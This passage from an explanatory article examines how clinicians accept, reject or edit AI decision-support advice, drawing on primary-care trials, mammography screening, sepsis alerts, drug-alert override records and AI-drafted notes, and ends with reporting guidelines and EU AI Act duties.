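The panel found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits where a red alert on the diagnosis remained. Pressing clinicians to cut the rate of such visits to zero could therefore lead them to accept false alarms or reword the note until the alert disappears.

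The bottom row shows the errors that the AI did not flag. By the panel's standard, one in five diagnoses and one in three treatment plans that the AI marked green contained an error. Judging by the width of the published intervals, visits left in red contained only about a sixth of all the diagnostic errors and a quarter of the treatment errors. For the choice of tests, the colour had no clear relationship with errors.

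### The trial of AI Consult

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether the tool helped patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unexpected emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable prescription.

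Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio instead favoured the tool, at 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), probably because each clinic's patients were unevenly split between the groups. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. The estimate favoured the tool within 14 of the 16 clinics. The adjusted estimate corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 13 fewer to one more, so the trial did not show a benefit.

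Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. These ratings may overstate the change in care, because clinicians could copy the AI's text into the record. The tool made little difference to how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, prescribed malaria drugs incorrectly, or diagnosed high blood pressure.

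#### One thousand red alerts

The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated the AI's advice, recorded whether the clinician had followed it, and judged whether that response was clinically justified. Agweyu and colleagues show the results as a flow diagram. Matching its labels to the published totals gives these counts:

| Experts' rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
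|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| All alerts | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Response justified | 180 (92%) | 86 (15%) | 18 (8%) | 284 |

The experts rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of it fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The usual measures have no place for the largest group, and the result depends almost entirely on where one puts it:

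| Partly followed advice counts as | Safe advice accepted | Unsafe advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 712 of 918 (78%) | 17 of 42 (40%) |
| Rejected | 180 of 918 (20%) | 33 of 42 (79%) |

The clinicians look too trusting if following part of the advice counts as acceptance, and far too suspicious if it counts as rejection. This choice also changes their measured ability to tell unsafe from safe advice, from a d′ of about 0.5 to roughly zero. With only 42 unsafe recommendations, the true value behind the 40% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 56%.

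The experts considered only 28.4% of the responses justified, but this does not necessarily mean that the clinicians had very poor judgment. Of the 716 unjustified responses, 487 were cases of partial adherence, and in at least 446 of those the clinician had followed part of some safe advice. The counts do not distinguish a clinician who gives a child the recommended oxygen but leaves out a leaflet on nutrition from one who hands over the leaflet but withholds the oxygen.

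The experts considered 180 cases of fully followed advice justified, and clinicians fully followed safe advice the same number of times, so the experts seem to have judged these responses by whether the advice was safe. They can't have done so consistently for rejections, because clinicians rejected neutral or unsafe advice 26 times and the experts considered only 18 rejections of any kind justified. Perhaps the clinician's own plan was also faulty in the remaining cases. The experts also may not have known the clinician's reasons, such as a patient being unable to pay for a test.

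#### Counting each recommendation

One remedy is to score each recommendation separately. Abaluck and colleagues did this for the Nigerian clinics, using GPT-5 to split the feedback into individual changes and compare each with the treating physician's plan.

| Effect on the health worker's plan | Recommended per patient | Followed per patient | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the physician's plan | 1.98 | 0.74 | 37% |
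| Further from it | 1.32 | 0.44 | 34% |
| Unclear | 0.45 | 0.09 | 19% |

The health workers followed about a third of the advice and were hardly more likely to follow a helpful recommendation than an unhelpful one. Recording only that the advice was "partly followed" would not have shown this. The workers were still satisfied with the advice and reported that it had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients.

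The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, because a recommendation can differ from it and still be reasonable. The measure also counts every recommendation equally, whether it is to take a life-saving drug or to drink water. Weighting recommendations by potential harm, as the NOHARM benchmark does, would address the second problem.

### Whether harmful advice spreads more easily

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button, and it saved the note as it stood at that moment. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians used this version. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response to the advice.

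The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). In 67 of these, the harmful advice appeared in the final record, fully in 25 and partly in 42. In 118 visits, the advice reduced a risk in the clinician's original note. The abstract says it removed the risk "fully" in all 118, but the results say fully in 67 and partly in 51. The paper concludes that clinicians took up 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice.

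That comparison is probably unfair to the clinicians, because the two rates measure different things. The 22% includes only clinicians who changed the plan and made it safer, while the 58% includes any final record that contained the harmful element, even if it was there from the start. When the researchers re-examined the 37 visits with major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing an unsuitable test or drug that the clinician had already chosen. Many of the 67 may therefore be 000 (both wrong, clinician stays wrong) rather than 100 (clinician gives up a right answer). The researchers could use the original notes to separate the two.

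The clinicians left a lot of good advice unused. In 362 visits, they continued with a potentially harmful plan even though the AI had given helpful guidance. In their follow-up, the reviewers found no patient whom the AI's harmful recommendations had injured.

### A second look at mammograms

German breast screening offers a simpler response to measure. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI. If a radiologist using it called a mammogram normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The system therefore recorded an initial decision,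 the advice and a response, as a clinician-first experiment does.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group:

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| AI considered the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist saw the alert after calling it normal | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Recalled for further tests | 541 |
| Diagnosed with cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and 19% of the women whose alerts they accepted had cancer. The other 873 acceptances were not necessarily mistakes, because accepting an alert only sends the mammogram to a group of radiologists, who recalled about half of the women.

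Nobody knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because the women concerned had no further tests unless the other radiologist was worried. If 1% of these women had cancer, radiologists accepted about 94% of the correct alerts. If 9.5% had cancer, which is half the rate among the accepted alerts, radiologists accepted 65%. Linking the rejected alerts to cancers diagnosed in later years would narrow this range.

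The AI also tagged 59% of the mammograms in this group as normal. The software calculated the tag for every woman but showed it only to radiologists using the AI, so PRAIM allows a comparison that most clinic studies lack, between radiologists who saw the tag and those who didn't.

| Mammograms the AI tagged normal | Radiologist could see the tag | Tag hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
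| Recalled | 1,905 (1.23%) | 1,162 (1.08%) |
| Cancers found | 20 (13 per 100,000) | 25 (23 per 100,000) |

Radiologists found cancers at little more than half the rate when they could see the tag, as one would expect if a "normal" tag made them less careful. But they also recalled slightly more women, which one would not expect from less careful reading. The difference in cancers found is of borderline statistical significance, and radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram, so they may have read the more worrying ones without it. Neither column includes cancers that everyone missed.

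Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled women at about the same rate. The study was not randomised, but the result changed little when they adjusted in several ways for differences between the groups.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis can kill within hours, so how quickly clinicians respond to an alert matters as well as what they decide. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, monitors hospital records and alerts staff when a patient may have sepsis. Clinicians evaluate an alert by opening a page and confirming or dismissing it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals and produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed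 sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

That makes roughly 10,700 alerts confirmed, 17,400 dismissed and 3,500 unanswered. A study that counted unanswered alerts as rejections would overstate how often clinicians disagreed with the system. The confirmations record what clinicians concluded, so they can't also be the standard for judging whether those conclusions were right. TREWS had a sensitivity of 82%, so about 18% of sepsis cases produced no alert for anyone to confirm or dismiss.

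Clinicians have responded very differently to alerts from another sepsis tool, the widely used Epic Sepsis Model. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. An outside evaluation cited in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* found that only 12% of its alerts were correct, or about seven false alarms for each real case. It may be understandable that staff ignore most of these alerts, but they probably miss correct ones as a result.

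The same review reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they did not. This is some of the best evidence that responding to an alert helps patients, but nobody randomly assigned clinicians to respond quickly. They may have responded faster to patients whose sepsis was obvious and easier to treat, and more slowly to patients who had several other illnesses and were more likely to die anyway. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies examined what happened after clinicians began receiving such alerts. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alerts, compared with about 60% without them.

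### Why patients may not do better

In primary care, most patients recover whatever the clinician decides, so even a large improvement in decisions may prevent very few bad outcomes. Suppose AI Consult prevents a treatment error in one visit out of 14, and one in 50 of those errors would have led to treatment failure. The failure rate would then fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 18.6. A trial would need roughly 290,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, before allowing for differences between clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from 20 to 10 per 1,000. For hospital admissions and deaths, which were rarer, they cite an estimate that detecting a modest effect would take more than 100,000 patients.

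The benefit may also come after the study's last follow-up call. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes over years, but the trial followed patients for only 14 days. In breast screening, finding more cancers helps patients only if they benefit from earlier treatment. More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were *ductal carcinoma in situ*, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and that would never have caused harm in some women.

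The Nigerian study suggests that AI may improve the notes more than the care, so some of the improvement may not be real. Bad advice can also offset the benefit of good advice. In Nigeria, the health workers made about six unhelpful changes for every ten helpful ones, so patients could expect to gain much less than they would from the helpful changes alone.

Finally, an outcome measure can make the wrong decision look better. In follow-up calls to Penda's patients, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Korom and colleagues also checked how many patients had sought care elsewhere, a possible sign that treatment had failed. Of the patients who had received an inappropriate drug, 7.9% had sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate drugs.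 Some patients probably went elsewhere to get a drug they did not need after the clinician refused it. By that measure, a clinician who correctly accepts the AI's advice to withhold an antibiotic can score worse than one who ignores it.

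## Override reasons, edits and logs in the clinical record

A patient's later health often says little about how well the clinician handled the advice, so reviewers have to rely on what the hospital recorded at the time. Suppose an AI marks a possible lung nodule, the radiologist reports a normal scan, and doctors find a cancer a year later. If the hospital kept only the radiologist's report, reviewers can't tell whether the AI marked anything or, if it did, whether the radiologist saw the mark and dismissed it. Running the scan through the software again may not help, because the hospital may have installed a newer version.

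To judge the response later, a reviewer needs a record of:

- the advice, and the version of the model that produced it
- the confidence shown with it, if any
- when the clinician saw it, which separates a rejected alert from one that nobody opened
- the initial decision, if the clinician made one before seeing the advice
- the final decision
- the clinician's reason

Software can save most of this automatically in an *audit log*, a timestamped list of what each user opened, clicked and changed, but the clinician has to give the reason.

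Five measures use these records. In the invented example below, clinicians accept 600 of 1,000 alerts and reject 400. The last two rows cover text that an AI drafts and a clinician signs.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections with a reason | Rejections with a recorded reason / all rejections | 300/400 = 75% |
| Agreement of the reason with the chart | Reasons that the chart supports / reasons checked | 180/300 = 60% |
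| Acceptances with a sign of checking | Acceptances where the clinician first opened a source, image or test result / all acceptances | 120/600 = 20% |
| Text changed | Words added, deleted or replaced / words in the final text | 27/300 = 9% |
| Planted errors left in | Planted errors still in the signed text / all planted errors | 12/40 = 30% |

Only the last measure includes a correct answer to judge the clinician's decision against. A clinician's reason for rejecting advice can match the chart even when the rejection was a mistake. For example, a doctor might promise to monitor a patient on a drug combination that nobody should prescribe, and then do so. The third measure misses clinicians who check without clicking, as many did in the eye-tracking experiments.

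### What drug alerts showed

Long before hospitals used language models, prescribing software warned doctors about dangerous drug combinations, allergies and doses, and often asked them for a reason when they overrode a warning. These alerts usually come from fixed rules, but researchers have spent years comparing doctors' recorded reasons with patients' charts.

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 24,849 drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals. Prescribers overrode 60.2% of the alerts and had to choose a reason from a list each time. The researchers examined eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in all. They first screened out dangerous combinations, such as sildenafil with nitroglycerin, which can make blood pressure fall sharply, and counted the remaining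 338 overrides (68.2%) as appropriate. A pharmacist then read the charts to check whether they supported the recorded reasons.

| Reason | Overrides | Passed the first screen | Chart supported the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 218 | 121 (56%) | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 84 | 35 (42%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 78 | 78 (100%) | 63 of 78 (81%) |
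| Other, with no explanation | 80 | 80 (100%) | 70 of 80 (88%) |
| All, including rarer reasons | 496 | 338 (68%) | 214 of 338 (63%) |

About two-thirds of the prescribers who promised to monitor the patient did not order the test in time. Only 214 of the 496 overrides (43%) both passed the screen and had support in the chart.

The 68.2% also depends partly on which reason the prescriber picked. Slight and colleagues sent overrides marked "already tolerated" or "other" on to chart review, and the published counts imply that all 158 passed the first screen. Only 156 of the 302 marked "will monitor" or "will adjust dose" passed. The sample came from the heaviest overriders, so the rates may not apply to other prescribers.

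#### Rates by type of alert

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) found that about 60% of overrides at a 793-bed teaching hospital were appropriate. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found that 79.5% of 307 overrides at two Saudi hospitals were appropriate. In both studies, the share varied widely between alert types. The table shows the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate. The interaction figure for Nanji and colleagues comes from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020).

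| Type of alert | Nanji and colleagues | Alsaidan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% | 86.5% |
| Patient allergy | 96.5% | 62.2% |
| Dose range | not reported | 88.9% |
| Cheaper or preferred drug available | 82.5% | not reported |
| Drug interaction | 62.0% | 83.9% |
| Unsuitable for patient's age | 26.4% | not reported |
| Unsuitable for patient's kidney function | 2.2% | not reported |

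If 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts are appropriate, the hospital should fix or remove many of those alerts. But if only 2.2% of overrides of kidney alerts are appropriate, it should find out why doctors reject the alerts. A hospital that knew only an overall rate of 60% could not tell that either step was needed.

The overall rate of appropriate overrides also depends on how researchers pick the cases. For most alert types, Alsaidan and colleagues reviewed about 37 overrides each, although duplicate-drug alerts accounted for nearly 80% of all overrides. Weighting each type by its number of overrides raises the rate from 79.5% to about 87%.

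Even for one type of alert, the share of overrides judged appropriate varies widely between studies. Among the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, it was 27% for kidney alerts in one intensive-care study and 87.5% in another. The alerts and patients may have differed, and research teams wrote their own criteria. Reviewers within a study agreed very closely (κ between 0.79 and 0.97), far more than the physicians who rated visits in Kenya, probably because the reviewers applied written rules to a narrow question. Their agreement shows that they applied the rules consistently, but the rules could still be wrong.

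Most of this research examined only overrides. Slight and colleagues' 68.2% is therefore the share of rejections that were right, not the share of wrong advice that prescribers rejected. Calculating the second figure would also have required reviewing the 9,883 alerts that prescribers accepted. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 200 overridden alerts and 182 that were not overridden, for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. Some doctors who heeded irrelevant alerts may have changed a sound prescription unnecessarily, and a review of overrides alone would have missed them.

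### Reasons that explain little

A high share of rejections with a recorded reason can largely reflect sites that require one. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) collected data on 3.1 million alerts from ten US sites. Clinicians overrode 91% of the alerts and gave a coded reason for 71% of the overrides. But three-quarters of all the reasons came from the two sites that required one. At the other eight, where a reason was optional, clinicians gave one for 37% of overrides, and the rate ranged from 8% to 82%.

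The lists of override reasons were part of the problem. One site offered 100 reasons. Seven offered reasons unrelated to drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", often because they used one list for every kind of alert. Clinicians chose these unrelated reasons nearly 85,000 times. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users choose the first item or a random one to get past the screen.

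Some codes also leave it unclear whether the clinician accepted or rejected the advice. In about 12,000 overrides, the clinician recorded an intention to follow the advice anyway, for example by stopping the other drug. In about 53,000, the clinician passed the responsibility on, with reasons such as "defer to pharmacist", although the software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist. The most common category was a promise to monitor the patient or take precautions. Only one site let clinicians order the precaution from the alert, and only for a few interactions. Elsewhere, they had to remember to do it separately. But adding an order button may not be enough, because the alerts in Slight and colleagues' study also let prescribers order follow-up tests, and many who promised to monitor the patient still did not.

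At the Saudi hospitals, doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43.4%. The second counts as a reason in the statistics, but it records only that a physician made the decision. Doctors typed an explanation in fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh".

Free text can still reveal things that codes miss. *Coded entry versus free-text and alert overrides* (Seidling, Paterno and colleagues, 2010) compared two hospital prescribing systems with the same interaction rules, one offering a list of reasons and the other a blank box. The reasons matched in only 46% of cases. Physicians with the blank box often wrote that the alert was inappropriate and explained why. But free text is hard to count, since these physicians wrote "will monitor as recommended" in 209 different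 ways.

Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, used such comments to find faulty alerts. They read samples of comments on 120 alert rules and found that 62 of the rules were broken, or 26% of all active rules in their system. Miliard, in *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, quotes some of the comments. "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" shows that a rule had got a potassium result wrong, and "cyclosporine is eye drops!" shows that a rule had treated eye drops as a drug taken by mouth. "You are stupid" doesn't identify a fault, but irritated comments still helped the researchers find broken rules. When they ranked the rules by the number of irritated words in their comments, 16 of the top 20 were broken. When they ranked them by the number of comments, only eight of the top 20 were broken, slightly worse than chance.

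Clinicians had been reporting these faults in a text box that nobody routinely read. If a hospital had counted their overrides as under-reliance, it would have blamed them for the software's mistakes.

### Edits to AI drafts

When an AI drafts text, the clinician's edits take the place of the override. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists reported 50 chest X-rays twice, once with AI and once without. In the round with AI, it suggested the next words in grey as they typed. They pressed Tab to accept a suggestion or kept typing to reject it.

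The last column in the table shows how closely the findings in each report match those in the X-ray's original report, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Radiologist | Suggestions accepted | Change in writing time with AI | Match without AI | Match with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.43% | −27% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 65.82% | −11% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 40.72% | +9% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| All | 59.45% | −8% | 0.40 | 0.37 |

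Radiologist 3 might have been the most careful reader or the one who rejected the most good advice. The acceptance rates can't show which, because nobody scored each suggestion as right or wrong. The match scores don't help much either, because they cover whole reports, the differences could be due to chance, and the original reports may contain mistakes.

A clinician may reject the AI's wording without disagreeing with its finding. For example, a radiologist might replace "the heart is normal in size" with "no cardiomegaly". Readers also reject many reports written by radiologists. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes an evaluation in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI-written chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of reports by radiologists, so the AI's faults probably don't account for all of the 29.5% of its reports that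 readers rejected.

#### Notes written by AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinic note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used one for 7,545 notes. Among the 960 notes with usable data, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, and the average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 14.9% of these notes unchanged.

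The physicians also rated 356 drafts and found errors that could cause serious harm in 19 of them (5.3%), such as a wrong dose or a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who did not have it. Taylor and colleagues do not report whether physicians edited the flawed drafts more than the others. If physicians were equally likely to edit drafts with and without serious errors, about 0.8% of notes, or 60 of the 7,545, would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. The real number is probably lower, since physicians usually fix errors they notice, but measuring it would require comparing the flawed drafts with the signed notes.

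The amount of text a clinician changes is a poor measure of how important the changes are. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" alters 0.3% of a 300-word note but reverses the finding, while rewording a paragraph to suit the physician's style might alter 20% without changing the medical content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* makes a similar objection to scores that measure the overall similarity of two notes. The amount of editing also varies by specialty. In the Davis pilot, ear, nose and throat surgeons changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice.

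*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians corrected errors, restored missing details and rewrote text to fit the conventions of their specialty. Those who faced more scrutiny over billing and legal risk reported putting more effort into editing. The amount of editing may therefore depend more on who will read the note than on the quality of the draft.

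One remedy is to sort the edits by kind. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) uses a language model to split the changes to a hospital discharge summary into single edits and label each one. The prompt includes a warning that clinicians sometimes introduce new errors or add facts that the earlier notes do not support. Unsupported facts are hard to judge from the record, because the clinician may have learned them at the bedside and not recorded them in those notes.

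The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard applied. A hospital that reports how many errors its clinicians leave in their notes therefore has to publish its definition of an error along with the rate.

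Clinicians' reports of how often they correct AI notes vary as much as the edit counts. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all the notes and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer.

#### Replies to patients

Many health systems also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports, from audit logs, that 75 staff at a health system in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. But the software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so an unused draft is weak evidence that anyone judged it inadequate.

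Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians check such drafts. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 draft replies, four of which contained planted serious errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One draft gave outdated vaccination guidance, and another described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

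Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the 20 physicians sent the draft unedited, and at least 65% left the error in. So for each error, at least 13 physicians missed it and at most nine sent the draft unedited, which means at least four edited the message but left the error in. Anyone who treated a logged edit as a sign of checking would have counted these physicians as careful. Only one physician corrected all four errors, and 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

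The simulation had no group that wrote replies without AI, so some physicians might have made the same mistakes unaided. That is plausible for the outdated vaccination guidance, but less plausible for a misspelt drug name, another of the four errors.

### When only rejection needs a reason

Hospitals usually ask clinicians to explain why they reject advice, but let them accept it with one click. A doctor who rejects ten pieces of advice a day and would spend 30 seconds explaining each rejection could save five minutes by accepting everything. The temptation to accept is strongest in doubtful cases, where a second look would be most useful.

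Wright and colleagues say that one purpose of requiring a reason for an override is to influence the clinician's behaviour. In their data, clinicians overrode 93% of alerts at the two sites that required a reason and 90% at the other eight, though the sites differed in many other ways. Choosing a code takes only a moment, so requiring a written paragraph might deter clinicians more. But earlier studies they cite found that when software required free text, users often typed a space or random characters.

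A hospital could remove the imbalance by asking for a reason after a random quarter of all responses, including acceptances. The doctor with 40 pieces of advice would still spend five minutes writing ten reasons, but could no longer avoid the work by accepting the advice. The hospital would also learn why clinicians accept advice, which override codes don't record.

The record may also matter in court. A reason written at the time can show that the clinician knew the risk and weighed it, which Wright and colleagues mention as one motive for collecting reasons. But the record also shows that the clinician overruled the software's warning. If the warning proves correct, a patient's lawyer will probably use it.

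Experiments with mock jurors suggest that clinicians have some reason to worry about liability. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. The physician's risk of liability was lower after accepting AI advice to provide standard care than after rejecting it. Rejecting advice to provide unusual care gave no similar protection. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found that participants were more likely to side with the patient when an AI had detected the abnormality that the radiologist missed than when the AI had missed it too.

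Mock jurors read a short summary and do not hear witnesses or deliberate for days, so these results can't predict verdicts. They also know what happened to the patient, which encourages them to judge the decision by its outcome. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 99 false alarms and then wrongly dismisses a real finding will face a jury only over that last decision. The 99 correct dismissals will help the defence only if the hospital has kept a record of them.

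### Reporting guidelines and European law

DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers early studies of AI decision support in live clinical use. Under the guideline, researchers should identify the version of the system, report how much clinicians used it, and describe its errors and malfunctions. They should also report how often users agreed with the system, when and why users departed from its recommendations, and whether they changed their minds because of it. Researchers who follow the guideline will therefore publish much of what readers need to interpret an acceptance rate, but readers will also need to know which recommendations were right.

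The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI medical devices as "high-risk" if they need an outside body's assessment before sale. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and hospitals that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise. Developers must design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

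The Act does not require clinicians to record an initial decision or a reason, so a hospital could comply and still be unable to calculate RAIR or RSR. Six months is also short, because a cancer that a radiologist dismissed may take years to appear, and a lawsuit may come even later.

As adopted, the Act would apply these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as 2 August 2028, so hospitals need to check the amended text for the current date.
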